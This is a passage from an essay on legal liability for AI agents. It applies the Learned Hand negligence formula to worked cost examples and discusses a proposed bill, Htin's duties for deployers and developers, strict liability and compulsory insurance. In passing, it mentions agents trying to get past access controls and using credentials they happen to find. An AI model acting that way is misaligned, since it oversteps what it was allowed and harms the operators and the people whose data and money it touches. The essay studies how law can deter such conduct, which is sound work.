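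A recklessness standard also gives operators a reason not to read their agents' logs. An operator who reads them learns about the agent's attempts to get past access controls, and that knowledge could later help a prosecutor, while an operator who never looks may be able to claim ignorance. US courts limit this defence by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but a prosecutor has to show that the avoidance was deliberate and not merely careless. The bill's standard for developers handles this better because it also covers those who had "reason to know" that their agents could hack. Using the same words for operators would give them less to gain from leaving the logs unread.

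### What the Learned Hand test requires

Victims don't have to wait for the bill, because they can already sue for negligence. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. US courts often judge what is reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company should take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

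Hand's case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, was about whether someone should have been watching. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the employee responsible for it was ashore. Hand decided that this barge needed someone aboard during working hours, because the harbour was crowded and other crews were constantly moving barges. He did not say that every barge always needs someone aboard.

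The same reasoning applies to the accounting agent. Suppose it has a 5% chance each year of paying a forged €40,000 invoice, an expected loss of €2,000. Phoning suppliers whenever their bank details change costs €500 a year and prevents 90% of this loss, or €1,800. An employer who doesn't make the calls is negligent under the formula. Hiring a clerk to watch the agent full time costs €45,000 a year and could save at most €2,000, so the formula doesn't require it.

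The answer changes if the potential harm is large enough. If an agent has a 5% chance each year of causing €4 million of damage, the expected annual loss is €200,000. A €45,000 clerk who prevents 30% of that saves €60,000, so the formula requires hiring one. But if an automatic limit has already removed most of the risk, the clerk may no longer be worth the cost. Negligence law can therefore require someone to watch an agent in one workplace and not in another.

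Courts would struggle to put numbers into the formula, because nobody has reliable figures for how often agents cause harm and there is no obvious price for the exposure of someone's medical records. Courts could also easily misuse the formula by assuming that a supervisor prevents every accident. In Anthropic's experiment, people rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and supervision that works this rarely is worth much less than its cost suggests.

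### Htin's duties for deployers and developers

The AI governance lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the burden side of the formula is just as unclear. A hospital may use AI to find tumours that doctors can't see. Asking a doctor to verify such a finding by eye would impose an almost infinite burden, so the formula would excuse the hospital for skipping the check. This is a fair criticism of human review, but the hospital could still take other precautions, such as ordering a second kind of scan.

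Like Green, Htin doubts that people can do the supervision that laws such as the EU AI Act call for. Htin would put specific duties on the companies instead.

The deployer would have to design the supervisor's job around what people can do. For a system that recommends loans, this would include showing staff when an application is unlike the data the model learned from, and having them practise on simulated failures, as pipeline controllers do. A deployer that skipped these steps to save money would be negligent if harm followed.

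The developer would have to show that people can oversee its product. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could prove it had followed a recognised risk-management standard, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Htin's reason is that the party who can prevent harm most cheaply should bear the responsibility. For example, 10,000 customers who each spend €1,000 a year checking an agent's deletions spend €10 million a year in total. If the developer could make most of those checks unnecessary by spending €2 million on a deletion delay, it should do so.

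Both companies would have to keep monitoring the system after release, and deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database. This would help estimate the missing probabilities. Once the database showed that agents often use credentials they happen to find, a developer could no longer call that behaviour unforeseeable.

The weakest part of the proposal is the defence it offers developers, because documents alone don't show that a supervisor can stop the agent. A developer should also have to provide test results, such as how many planted errors supervisors caught.

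Developers can also use contracts to shift responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers changed its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can decide which company bears the cost, but it generally doesn't stop an outsider from suing the developer. It could still weaken the developer's reason to add the €2 million deletion delay, because the savings would go to its customers.

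Ohm would go further than Htin and make developers strictly liable, which would spare victims from proving that anyone was careless. Htin worries that this would discourage innovation and could stifle open-source developers, who can't control what others do with their models. But strict liability has a clear advantage over negligence, because a court would not have to decide how much supervision was reasonable.

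### Harm that money can't repair

One objection to relying on liability is that compensation comes too late to undo some harms. It can pay for rebuilding a database, but it can't make exposed medical records private again or bring back a patient who died because a hospital's systems failed.

The threat of liability can still change what a company does beforehand, as Hawley expects his bill to do. He told the hearing that developers would take more care over how they train agents if they knew they would be held responsible for the damage. But the threat can only affect how a company handles a risk it has recognised. Knight Capital bore all of its $460 million trading loss, so it had a strong reason to check its servers, but nobody did. A rule that requires a specific control, such as a limit on each payment, can protect people even when the company hasn't thought about the danger.

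Liability also gives a company much less reason to take precautions when the harm is larger than its assets. Suppose a company worth €2 million runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing €100 million of harm. The expected harm is €1 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is €20,000. A precaution that costs €200,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent €500,000 of expected harm but save the company only €10,000, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

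Murphy wants prison sentences for executives, which would not depend on the company's wealth. Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. To cover the full €100 million, an insurer would have to charge at least €1 million a year, or about €500,000 if the company took the precaution. The company would then save roughly €300,000 a year by taking it. Htin adds that insurers see accidents at many companies and can notice patterns that a single company would miss.

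This works only if the insurer can verify that the precaution is in place, which is easier for an automatic deletion delay than for an attentive supervisor. The insurer would also need some idea of how often agents fail, and for now it would have to guess. If it guessed too high, the company might be unable to afford the cover and have to stop using even a safe agent.
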